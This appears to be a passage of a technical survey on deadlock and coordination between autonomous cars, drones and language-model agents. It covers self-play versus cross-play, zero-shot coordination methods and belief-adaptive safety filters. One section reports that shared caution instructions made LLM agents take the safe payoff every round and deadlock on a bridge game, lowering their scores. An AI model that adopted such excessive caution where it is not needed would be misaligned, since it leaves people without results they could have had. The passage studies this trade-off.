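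| Opinion dynamics | The same idea of what counts as success, and readable movement | No guarantee |

A company can resolve most deadlocks within its own fleet, for instance by letting the car with the higher serial number go first. Between companies, random delays and opinion dynamics require the least formal agreement, since they rely on watching the other car.

An opinion-guided car adapts to every other car, so it can be exploited. When it meets a stubborn car that always goes, it waits and scores 1 while the stubborn car scores 2. Two opinion-guided cars average 1.5 each. A company therefore gains by making its cars stubborn, as long as few others do the same. If two stubborn cars crash and score −10 each, the advantage disappears once stubborn cars make up about 4 percent of traffic. If safety filters turn that crash into a standoff worth 0, the advantage lasts until a third of all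 cars are stubborn, and one meeting in nine then ends in a standoff. By making each clash less harmful, filters also make it more attractive to never give way. Standoffs do cost companies something, through blocked streets and staff call-outs. If a standoff scores −1 for each car, the stubborn share settles at a fifth.

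## Learned agents that meet partners they were not trained with

Most remedies for deadlock need the two agents to share something, such as a priority rule or a way of reading each other's movements. Agents that learn together by trial and error acquire this without anyone designing it. They also acquire a model of their partner, in the form of habits that only work if the partner behaves in a certain way rather than a separate component that makes predictions.

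Suppose a designer trains two cars together on the narrow street until they stop crashing. The payoffs don't favour either car, so chance early in training decides who goes first. In one run, the cars learn to let the eastbound car go first, and in a second run with different random numbers, they learn to let the westbound car go first. Each policy does perfectly in *self-play*, where it is paired with copies of itself, with one car scoring 2 and the other 1, an average of 1.5.

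*Cross-play* pairs agents developed separately. If an eastbound car from the first run meets a westbound car from the second, both go and each scores −10. If the eastbound car comes from the second run and the westbound car from the first, both wait and score 0. Mixed pairs therefore average −5, and neither designer would have seen this problem in the training scores.

The first policy has in effect learned that westbound cars wait. Once its training partners had adopted that habit, it got almost no practice with westbound cars that don't wait, so its behaviour towards them is close to arbitrary. An explicit intention model at least includes a probability that the westbound car will wait, which the planner can lower when the model's predictions start to fail.

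The Diplomacy program DORA had this trouble with versions of itself trained from a different random start. Micah Carroll and colleagues had shown the same problem in 2019 with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and make and deliver soups. Agents trained in self-play did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained with that model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

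### Training for strangers

Researchers call the general problem *zero-shot coordination*. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a setting in which independently trained agents meet at test time without having communicated or adapted to each other. The developers may agree beforehand on a general training rule, such as "don't rely on arbitrary labels", but not on anything specific to the game, such as "eastbound cars go first".

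*Other-play*, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a rule of this kind. It looks for relabellings that leave a game unchanged, such as swapping east and west on the narrow street. During training, the partner's policy $\pi_2$ goes through a randomly chosen relabelling $\phi$, and the agents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

where $J$ is their average joint score. A convention that depends on the labels fails whenever the relabelling reverses it, so training discards it.

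In the standard example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two players from separate training runs match only one time in nine. Other-play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one that a player can identify without a label.

The narrow street has no such option. With east and west interchangeable, two cars do best in a single round if each goes with probability 3/26, about 11.5 percent. This earns 0.17 points per car, hardly better than the randomised equilibrium. Other-play prevents the cars from relying on a convention they don't share, but they still need something like a random delay to get through.

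Other-play also fails to rule out conventions that don't come from a symmetry. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players give each other hints about their cards, and one group may take a colour hint to mean "play this card" while another takes it to mean "keep it". *Off-belief learning*, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, has each agent interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so that an action conveys only what it directly reveals. The agent still assumes that its partner will play sensibly from now on.

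This keeps an agent from misreading signals, but also from using helpful ones. If the oncoming car on the narrow street slows down, a driver trained this way notices that the car could now stop more easily, but doesn't take the slowing as an offer to give way.

### Self-play driving

Self-play has also produced some of the best driving policies in simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained at Apple without human driving data. The simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users on a map and simulated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. A single network with six million parameters controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian.

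Each road user had its own random reward weights, so that the policy would learn to cope with different kinds of partner. The weights set how much factors such as collisions, red lights and staying in the middle of the lane counted in each one's reward. Each road user could observe its own weights but not the others'. Some simulated drivers were cautious, others often ran red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic.

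The policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks it had not trained on, and averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites about one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco.

These figures aren't comparable. One comes from a simulation, and *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes the 3 million kilometres as the result of a self-play evaluation, in which the policy shared the road with itself.

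Its results with unfamiliar traffic were weaker. On the Waymax benchmark, where the other cars follow a simple distance-keeping rule, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that the policy was at fault in five and could have avoided them. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so that is at best about one avoidable collision per 900 kilometres. The scenes are full of merges and turns, which are harder than ordinary driving, and the scripted cars sometimes swerved straight into the policy's car. These two factors probably explain part of the large gap. On another benchmark, CARLA, a third of the policy's infractions were gridlocks that the simulator's own traffic caused.

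The population in Gigaflow was also less varied than it looks. *SHRED* (2026) notes that the variety comes mainly from inputs to one shared network. Aggressive and cautious drivers learn from the same experience, so they can differ in style but share unwritten rules about who gives way. *TerraZero* (2026) adds that all of Gigaflow's training used synthetic maps.

### The attempt in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu tried to build a similar system that they could eventually run on a real car in their city. They used a detailed map of Tartu and randomised the reward weights, as Gigaflow did. Their two models were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 and 630 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. On one of the CARLA benchmarks, the models scored about 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93.

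In 17 percent of the CARLA scenarios, the policy's car got blocked. Sometimes it stopped in the middle of a tight turn although it had room to finish. In other cases it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it, and both cars braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the situation. Sisask and colleagues don't say how many blockages were of each kind.

The standoff is the narrow-street problem again, but here a CARLA script controlled the oncoming vehicle. A script that waits for the road to clear will not move while the other car blocks it. In training, every moving car was a copy of the policy and could help resolve such a standoff. Sisask and colleagues list the policy's overreliance on other vehicles' cooperation as one of its failings.

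In another of their tests, two cars driven by copies of the policy approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. They never collided in 63 scenarios, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 percent of them, and hiding the line from the cars changed the outcome in only one. The copies had learned from one another to negotiate a junction without using the rule that human drivers rely on. A person on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, and would be wrong about three times in five.

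### A little human data

One way to avoid this is to keep the policy close to human habits during self-play, as with the Diplomacy program Diplodocus. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measures how much human data it takes to reduce this divergence.

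In one study, a driving policy earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Trained by self-play alone, it caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenes when tested among replays of recorded human traffic. The researchers then trained it again with a penalty for straying from a small network that imitated 30 minutes of human driving, and the rate fell to 0.7 percent. A policy that learned only by imitation, from 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes. However, the policy trained with the penalty left the road in 1.4 percent of scenes, against 0.6 percent for the one trained by self-play alone.

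In one replayed scene, the self-play policy drives through a narrow gap, while the version trained with human data waits for the other cars to pass. The replayed cars can't react, so a policy scores better if it fits in with what the human drivers did, and the test can't show whether those drivers would have made room.

*TerraZero* criticises a related method for penalising departures from recorded driving, arguing that this ties the policy to the recordings and stops self-play from exploring beyond them. How much this matters depends on the traffic, since the penalty helps as long as most other drivers resemble the people in the recordings.

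### Learning to back up

*CoPark* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play for parking, where cars meet in tight spaces and one often has to reverse. A car that sticks to its planned path parks accurately but can't make way for others, while one that learns everything from rewards can make way but struggles to park precisely.

CoPark first computes a path for each car as if nothing else were moving, and the learned policy starts out with a strong preference for following it. When another car gets close and is still approaching, that preference weakens a lot for speed and only a little for steering. The car can then brake, wait or reverse while staying lined up with its parking space.

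The cars received no specific reward for giving way, but they learned to queue, to pass each other in tight corridors and to reverse to let another car through. Once both cars have entered the narrow street, one has to reverse, which the barrier-function robots in the previous section never did on their own. In tests on recorded parking lots, CoPark parked successfully in about 70 to 85 percent of attempts and collided in 3 to 6 percent. The other cars in these tests either replayed their recorded paths without reacting to CoPark's car or followed those paths but braked for it.

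### What a varied league changes

Gigaflow varied the style of its partners. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) instead tested varying how the partners learned, using racing drones. The drones fly through seven gates at up to 22 metres per second, and several may try to enter the same narrow gate at once.

They compared four ways of training. The first ignores opponents. In the second, four drones learn together, always with the same partners. In the third, a drone trains against earlier versions of itself. The fourth is a league, in which the opponents are earlier versions of the learner three quarters of the time and otherwise come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these policies ignore opponents, and the other 16 learned with fixed partners.

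| Training | Average lap in mixed simulated races | Four copies racing each other |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores opponents | 4.93 s | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Fixed partners | 5.02 s | about 60% of the race completed |
| Earlier versions of itself | 5.06 s | about 90% completed |
| Varied league | 4.96 s | about 90% completed |

The lap times come from 64,000 races between drones trained by all the methods. The drones that ignored opponents won most often but failed to finish most of their races. League-trained drones finished more often than any others and were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than the fastest.

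The drones trained with fixed partners almost never collided with those three partners, because each had learned a racing line that fitted the others'. When a drone raced copies of itself, they all tried to take the same line. A policy trained in a team where every agent had a different role can therefore coordinate badly with its own copies.

When racing copies of itself, the league-trained policy handled crowding better than the policy trained only against its own earlier versions. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, it still completed 56 percent of the race on average. Averaged over all group sizes, it crashed in 23 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for the policy that ignored opponents.

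In real races between two or three league-trained drones, every drone finished. In races between four, the drones completed 91 percent of the race on average. The policy had never raced a human pilot, but it completed every one-on-one race against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, who completed 53 percent on average. Geles and colleagues observed that Schaepper took more risks when he fell behind and often crashed as a result, while the drones kept the same safety margins.

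The simulated comparison somewhat favours the league, because many of the test opponents came from the same training methods as the practice pool. A pool of 20 policies from one laboratory is also weak evidence of how another laboratory's software will behave. But the league included some opponents that never give way, which ordinary self-play leaves out.

### Language models and the light bulb

Language models might be better at coordinating with unfamiliar partners, since different companies train them on much the same human writing. Hayler and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this with games small enough to show exactly where coordination fails.

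In *Cat and Dog*, Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to work out which it is. They share all points. Alice has these options:

- end the game for 1 point;
- remove the wall, which costs 5 points and lets Bob see the animal;
- switch on a light that Bob can see, or leave it off, for free.

If Alice doesn't end the game, Bob can either stop for half a point or guess the animal, which scores 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

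Removing the wall earns them 5 points, because Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly. Using the light could earn them 10, but only if both know whether "on" means cat or dog. If Bob always guesses from the light and reads it correctly with probability $q$, signalling earns $20q-10$ points on average, so it beats removing the wall only if $q$ is above 75 percent. For strangers with no agreed code, $q$ is 50 percent and signalling earns an average of 0 points.

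Alice doesn't remove the wall under worst-case planning either. Bob could see a cat and say "dog", which would leave them at −15, so her maximin action is to take the 1 point and stop. To get 5, she must assume that Bob wants points and will use what he sees, and to get 10 she must also know his private code for the light. Other-play and off-belief learning both lead to the 5. Under other-play, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" makes any code for the light wrong half the time. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random and stops, so Alice does better to remove the wall.

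Most leading language models tried to get the 10. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that neither code was inherently better, but still switched the light on for a cat because that seemed the usual convention. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall.

### The narrow tunnel

Another of the games closely resembles the narrow street. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to swap places. Only one fits on the middle tile. If both try to enter it at once, neither moves. They lose a point every turn until they have swapped.

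Hayler and colleagues had each model write a program for both players in advance, then combined halves of programs by different models. Claude Opus 4.5's program had the agent heading right give way, while GPT-5.2's had it go first. The combined programs get stuck in both arrangements. When Claude Opus 4.5's half controls the agent heading right, both agents wait, and when GPT-5.2's half does, both keep trying to enter the middle tile.

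The table gives the programs' average scores. "Own" means both halves come from one program. "Others" pairs a program with programs by the other four models. The last column for each game adds the shared instructions described below.

| Model | Cat and Dog, own | Others | Others, with instructions | Tunnel, own | Others | Others, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | −3.0 | 4.5 | −5.3 | −13.3 | −7.9 |
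| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | −1.6 | 4.7 | −5.0 | −17.0 | −6.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 | −5.2 | −17.1 | −19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 4.7 | −5.0 | −34.8 | −29.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 4.4 | −36.8 | −26.9 | −17.3 |
| Average | 9.8 | −0.5 | 4.5 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −16.0 |

A developer who tested only against the model's own program would conclude that Cat and Dog was solved. Testing against a second program by the same model sometimes reveals the problem. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged −7.5 with one another because the model chose different codes on different occasions. Gemini 3 Pro always chose the same code, so its programs scored a perfect 10 with one another.

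The models did much better in the tunnel when they chose each move as the game went on. Two copies of GPT-5.2 failed only 2 percent of the time, and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast never failed. The researchers tried this version only with copies of the same model.

Shared associations sometimes help. In a game with the choices A, B and C and cards numbered 1 and 2, almost all the models matched A with 1 and C with 2. They averaged 9.5 out of 10 with each other, compared with 8 for the safe option. But a model can't easily identify which of its associations others share. For example, alphabetical order puts cat before dog in English, but *Hund* before *Katze* in German.

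### Why more reasoning doesn't reliably help

With more reasoning, some models detect that no shared code exists. When Hayler and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5 from low to high, the share of games in which it removed the wall rose from 0 to 74 percent. For Grok 4.5, the share rose from 26 to 49 percent.

Smaller models, if anything, did worse with more reasoning effort. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort. At higher effort, these models' reasoning more often led to the assumption that their partner would share a convention. Newer models aren't always better either. Even at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 11 percent of games, compared with about 75 percent for the older GPT-5.2.

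GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall less often, in about 5 percent of games, and it switched the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Longer reasoning improves a prediction when the answer follows from the rules of the game, but here the answer depends on a choice the partner makes for no particular reason, and the most a model can do by reasoning is recognise this.

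### Shared instructions and the cost of caution

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their models the same short text about how to coordinate, called a *coordination-friendly definition*. It serves the same purpose as an agreed training rule in zero-shot coordination. Their handwritten version tells the model to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The model has to check whether an equivalent signal would have worked just as well, and whether the two players' roles could be reversed.

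In Cat and Dog, the instructions worked almost completely. When models played move by move, Grok 4.1 Fast's average score when paired with a copy of itself rose from −0.75 to 5, and the rate of bad outcomes fell from 53 percent to zero. In a test of four models, every pairing scored exactly 5. Examples of good coordination from other games helped much less. Across nine games, the instructions reduced failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

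They did little for programs written in advance, apart from Cat and Dog and one other game. The improvement in the tunnel, from −21.8 to −16.0, is about equal to the margin of error. Avoiding arbitrary roles doesn't get the agents through the tunnel, because one of them still has to go first.

Caution lowered scores in games where the players could have learned from each other. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players can agree on a code by watching what happens in the first rounds. Without the instructions, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 averaged 96 and 83 points. With them, both took the safe 5 points in every round and ended with 50.

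In another game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, with a penalty of 1,000 points. Without instructions, Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14 percent of games, and its average score of −150 shows that these failures were collapses. With instructions, the bridge held, but the failure rate rose to 30 percent because the agents deadlocked, each waiting for the other to step on first. More failures of this kind are acceptable if they prevent collapses with such a large penalty, and Hayler and colleagues also prefer too much caution to too little. But excessive caution is also a weakness of off-belief learning, and they regard avoiding it without losing robustness as an open problem.

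### As more of the traffic is automated

How much any of this matters depends on whom an agent meets. Suppose three companies run equal numbers of automated cars, and that cars meet at random. One company's car then meets:

| Automated share of traffic | Human drivers | Copies of itself | Other companies' cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 30% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

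Robotaxis tend to gather in the same few districts, so in those streets the lower rows would come sooner than the national figures suggest.

In the top row, a model of human drivers covers nearly every encounter, so a policy anchored to recorded human driving is a sensible choice. That model goes out of date as people get used to automated cars and as fewer drivers are human. The recordings may still be useful then, because if every company keeps its cars close to the same human habits, those habits can serve as a convention that separately built cars share, much like the agreed lever. This is a guess, since Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policy with copies of itself, replayed human drivers and cars that follow a simple rule, but not with another developer's policy.

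Copies of the same agent are the easiest partners to prepare for, because a company can run them against each other in simulation as often as it likes. This practice is necessary. When the drones flew with four identical policies that ignored each other, they nearly always crashed at the first gate, although each flew faultlessly alone. Self-play removes most of these crashes, but it can do so by teaching the fleet rules that only its members follow, like the ones the Tartu cars used at junctions.

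Other companies' cars are harder to prepare for, and with three or more companies of equal size they make up most of the automated cars that any one car meets. A league helps only if it contains policies that behave like theirs. Recordings of competitors' cars can't react to anything new, so the direct test is cross-play between the actual policies, but the number of pairings grows quickly. If five companies each have two software versions on the road, there are 45 pairs of different policies to test, and every new version adds at least nine more. An independent body could run these tests without any company seeing another's software, since a simulator only needs each policy's actions.

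## Limits on the other agent that change with the evidence

Even if a company runs every cross-play test it can, its cars will meet drivers and software versions it never tested. A car can handle them by starting with wide limits on what the other agent might do and narrowing them as it observes that agent. Several research groups have built planners that work this way, all of which give up part of the worst-case guarantee, though to different degrees.

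### A belief update on the narrow street

Suppose car A has no idea whether B means to go, and puts the chance at 50 percent. Every half second, A checks whether B has slowed down. A driver who means to wait slows noticeably in 80 percent of these intervals. A driver who means to go slows in 20 percent of them, perhaps for a pothole. If B slows, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{go}\mid\text{slows})=\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.5}=0.20.$$

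This is still above the break-even figure of 2/13, or about 15 percent, so A holds back. If B slows again, the same calculation starts from 0.20 and gives 5.9 percent. A now expects 1.29 points from going and 0.06 from waiting, so it goes.

With these likelihoods, the odds that B will go fall by a factor of four after each half second in which B slows, and rise by a factor of four after each half second in which it doesn't. With a crash payoff of −1,000, the break-even chance is about 0.2 percent, and B would have to slow five times in a row before A went. That takes two and a half seconds, in which A covers 25 metres at 10 metres per second.

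As in the earlier probing example, repeated slowdowns aren't independent evidence, so the fifth adds much less than the first.

### A disturbance set that shrinks

A belief is a probability, while worst-case planning needs a set. Sankar and Han (2019), in *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the probability to scale the set. Their planner assumes that each human driver is either aggressive or cautious (levels 0 and 1 in level-k reasoning). The disturbance set for a driver's position is

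$$\bar{\mathcal W}=\mathcal W_m\oplus P_0\,\mathcal W_d,$$

where $P_0$ is the probability that the driver is aggressive. $\mathcal W_m$ covers errors in the simplified model of how cars move, and $\mathcal W_d$ covers errors from not knowing the driver. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the two errors can add up. If they can reach 0.5 and 3 metres, the planner allows for 3.5 metres when $P_0$ is 1 and for 1.7 metres when it is 0.4.

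The planner starts with $P_0=1$, so it treats every new driver as aggressive. At each half-second step it compares what the driver did with what each type would have done, adds a fixed amount to the probability of the closer type, and rescales the two so that they sum to 1. If both types would have done the same thing, the probabilities stay the same. If the fixed amount is 0.2, five cautious actions in a row bring $P_0$ down to 0.40. This is simpler than Bayes' rule, but strong evidence counts no more than weak evidence.

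Sankar and Han simulated a lane change on a three-lane highway:

| Disturbance set | Collisions | Lane changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 78% |
| Shrinks with the evidence | 2% | 93% |
| Full size throughout | 1% | 75% |

Every human driver in the scene was cautious, so shrinking the set was always right, although the planner did not have this information. The planner would do worse with a mixture of drivers. The scaling is also questionable. If a driver has a 40 percent chance of being aggressive, the formula always allows for an error of 40 percent of the full size, even though the error may reach its full size 40 percent of the time. The planner is protected only against errors inside the shrunken set, and a misjudged aggressive driver can cause larger ones.

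*Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (2024) describes a planner that learns, while driving, the set of actions to expect from the other vehicle, because guarding against everything that vehicle could do may leave no feasible plan. The learned set can be too small, since a driver who hasn't braked hard yet may have had no reason to.

### A time limit on hostility

Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, limit how long the other driver can be hostile. Their planner imagines that every other driver is dangerous for the first $T_{\text{adv}}$ seconds of the plan and behaves normally after that. It gives each of them the cost

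$$J_i=\int_0^{T_{\text{adv}}} g_{\text{adv}}\,dt+\int_{T_{\text{adv}}}^{T} g_{\text{coop}}\,dt.$$

The hostile cost $g_{\text{adv}}$ grows with the distance to the planner's car, so the imagined driver tries to close in. The normal cost $g_{\text{coop}}$ is lower when the driver stays in the lane and keeps a sensible speed and a safe distance. The planner looks for a Nash equilibrium of this game, follows its own part of the solution for a short time, and solves the game again.

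On the narrow street, with both cars at 10 metres per second, A needs a gap of 18 metres if B accelerates for half a second and then brakes hard. That is more than the 12.5 metres A needs if B brakes at once, and less than the 21.1 metres it needs in the full worst case.

In one simulation, a car planning 15 seconds ahead met an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road. With $T_{\text{adv}}=0$, the car hardly left its line, because the plan assumed the other vehicle would swerve if necessary. With $T_{\text{adv}}=5$ seconds, it moved outwards. A small shift was enough because it delayed any collision past five seconds, when the plan assumed the other driver would no longer try to cause one. A driver who has fallen asleep could still cause a collision after that time.

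Chiu and colleagues suggest choosing the longest hostile period, $T_{\text{adv}}$, that changes the normal plan only a little. This limits protection to whatever barely affects the plan, so data on how long drivers look away from the road would be a better basis for the choice. The limit doesn't yet change with evidence, though they propose, as future work, a longer hostile period for drivers who behave worse. They prove no safety guarantee, and their solver finds equilibria that are only locally optimal.

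### Predictions that widen when the model fits badly

Shrinking a set is only safe if the planner can also enlarge it. The confidence-based method of Fisac and colleagues does this with $\beta$, the reliability parameter from inverse reinforcement learning, which they treat as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person. A low value may mean, for example, that the person is avoiding a puddle the robot can't see.

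The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them after every action. Suppose A has started into the narrow stretch and gives a 90 percent probability to $\beta$ being 0.25, in which case B goes 6 percent of the time. A gives the other 10 percent to $\beta$ being 0, in which case the model is useless and B's choice is a coin toss. The chance that B goes is then about 10 percent, so A carries on. If B now edges forward, the probability that $\beta$ is 0 rises to 48 percent and the chance that B goes rises to 27 percent, so A stops after a single surprising action. The robot also gives old evidence less weight over time, so it doesn't keep trusting a person indefinitely because they were predictable earlier.

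Sixteen people walked 48 paths in a room, and the researchers replayed the paths to a simulated quadcopter that had to fly past. In one layout, people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot that adjusted its confidence in its model of the person almost always kept a safe distance. Robots with a fixed high or low confidence came closer to the person and took longer to reach their goal. When people walked to a destination the robot didn't know, all three kept similar distances, but the adjusting robot was several seconds faster. Because the paths were recorded, people couldn't react to the robot, and the model also assumes that people don't react.

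The guarantee is probabilistic. The planner combines a worst-case bound on how far the quadcopter can stray from its path with predicted probabilities of where the person will be, and rejects paths with more than a 1 percent chance of collision. To save time, it uses the highest chance at any single moment as the chance for the whole path. A path with a 0.9 percent chance of collision at each of five moments therefore passes, although its total chance could be as high as 4.5 percent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

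Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, apply the same idea to a reachability filter. They estimate $\beta$ and whether the human driver is leading or following, then discard paths that are very unlikely given these estimates. The strongest braking, acceleration and steering in the remaining paths become the new limits of the disturbance set. When no version of the model fits the driver's behaviour, the disturbance set returns to the car's physical limits.

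They simulated a roundabout 20 times for each kind of driver. With drivers who followed the model, the filter's override rate fell from 23.3 to 4.7. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot, the rate was 41.7, close to the full worst-case filter's 42.1. There were no collisions in either case, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate above 10 percent. When they removed the confidence estimate and trusted the model completely, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25 percent of runs.

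### One plan for each intention

A planner can also take into account that it will soon know more. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, compute one plan for each intention the other agent might have. The plans must be identical up to a *branching time* $t_b$, when the planner expects to know which intention is right. It chooses them to minimise the average cost

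$$\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,J(\text{plan}_\theta),$$

where $b(\theta)$ is the current probability of intention $\theta$. Each plan must avoid a collision with the version of the other agent that has that intention, and each version responds to the plan made for it.

Suppose A is driving at 10 metres per second and is 30 metres from the narrow stretch, and B's chance of going is 50 percent. A planner that expects never to learn more starts braking now. A contingency planner first estimates how long it will take to find out what B will do. Peters and colleagues do this by running the belief update on the movements they predict, until the planner would be about 96 percent sure in every case. With the likelihoods above, that takes three slowdowns, or a second and a half. A can hold its speed for that long, losing no time if B yields, and still have 15 metres left, enough to stop by braking at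 3.3 metres per second squared.

In simulated encounters with a jaywalking pedestrian and with a car that might change lanes, contingency games failed in less than 1 percent of runs. A planner that assumed its uncertainty would never shrink also failed in less than 1 percent, but it drove less efficiently. Planners that committed to a single prediction failed significantly more often. The simulated people always had one of the intentions on the planner's list and acted on it as the planner's model predicted.

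The plans are safe only if the list includes the true intention and the evidence arrives in time. In the street example, A can wait nearly a second past the branching time before it must brake at its hardest. Computation is another limit, because every combination of intentions needs its own branch. Three cars with two possible intentions each make eight branches instead of two, and the solver then takes roughly 64 times as long.

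Researchers have kept developing such plans. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) gives each of several agents its own set of intentions, and *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) branches on sampled reactions of the other car.

### Filters that allow for a change of belief

A filter with changing limits can certify a state as safe and a moment later classify it as unsafe. Suppose the cars on the street are 20 metres apart, both travelling at 10 metres per second, and the evidence so far has led A's filter to assume that B won't accelerate. Under that limit A doesn't have to brake until the gap is 18.75 metres, so the filter lets it drive on. If B then accelerates, the filter restores the full disturbance set, under which A should have started braking at 21.1 metres, so A is already in the avoid set.

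*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) solves this by making the robot's belief part of the state. Its filter solves the reachability equation for positions, speeds and belief together, so the avoid set includes situations in which the other agent's next few actions would widen the limits too late for the robot to respond. At each moment, the filter allows for any action that fits at least one type whose probability is above a threshold. No type is ruled out permanently, so if a type's probability rises back above the threshold, its actions become possible again, and the computation already accounts for this.

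The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, that the other agent never does something that only types below the threshold would do. As long as this holds, a robot that starts in a safe state can reach its goal without a collision, even if the other agent is trying to mislead it. With a threshold of zero, the filter is an ordinary worst-case filter.

They tested it with a car approaching someone crossing the road, either on foot at up to 2 metres per second or on a Segway at up to 8. A small version of the problem could be solved almost exactly on a grid. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs for each planner, first with an opponent who kept to the 20 percent threshold and then with one who also used actions from types as unlikely as 5 percent.

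| Planner | Failures, threshold respected | Average time | Failures, threshold broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest type | 11% | 4.5 s | 16.4% |
| Ignores types now below the threshold | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% |
| Always guards against both types | 0% | 6.3 s | 0% |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.7 s | 3.3% |

The Deception Game filter was almost as fast as the planner that trusts the likeliest type, and it was as safe as the worst-case planner until the opponent violated the filter's assumption about its behaviour. After that, the filter was hardly safer than the planner that ignores unlikely types.

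The full problem has 18 dimensions, too many for a grid, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the filters. The approximation removes the formal guarantee from all of them, including the worst-case one. Against an opponent trained to cause collisions within the threshold, the Deception Game filter failed in 5.7 percent of runs. The worst-case filter failed in 22.3 percent of runs, and either failed or ran out of time in 84.6 percent.

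### Certifying a filter that can be wrong

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) gives such an approximate filter a statistical guarantee instead. It builds on *conformal prediction*, which uses the results of sample runs to bound how often new runs of the same kind will fail. In 20,000 simulated encounters with the deceptive pedestrian, the filter failed 438 times. If the true failure rate were above 2.66 percent, the chance of seeing so few failures would be at most about one in 100,000. The certified safety level is therefore 97.34 percent.

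Most of those failures happened when the pedestrian did something outside the limits the car had inferred. This occurred in 475 runs, 338 of which failed. The other 19,525 runs had 100 failures, about 0.5 percent. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the car's inference would be correct, and certified the filter only for starting states where the classifier predicted it would be. In a fresh set of 20,000 runs, the filter failed 107 times, which certifies a safety level of 99.21 percent.

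The two figures cover different sets of encounters, since part of the improvement comes from excluding the hard ones. The classifier rejected about 4.7 percent of starting states in its own test. In those states, the car has to hand over to a human driver or a more cautious filter, and the neural worst-case filter, which failed in 22.3 percent of runs, would be a poor choice. But without the classifier, the designer can raise the certified level only by making the filter stricter everywhere, including where it works well. Hu found that this rejected far more encounters for the same level of safety.

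The certificate also applies only to opponents like the simulated one. Hu argues that a less aggressive opponent should cause no more failures, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof. The method assumes that the filter's interventions don't change how the other agent behaves, which is unlikely with human drivers.

### When the slowing is a feint

All these methods treat cooperative behaviour as evidence of cooperative intent, so an agent could slow down until A commits and then go. In the worked example, if the filter's threshold is 20 percent, two slowdowns are enough to remove "B goes" from the set. If B then speeds up, the probability of "B goes" rises from 5.9 to 20 percent within half a second and it returns to the set, but A may already be in the narrow stretch.

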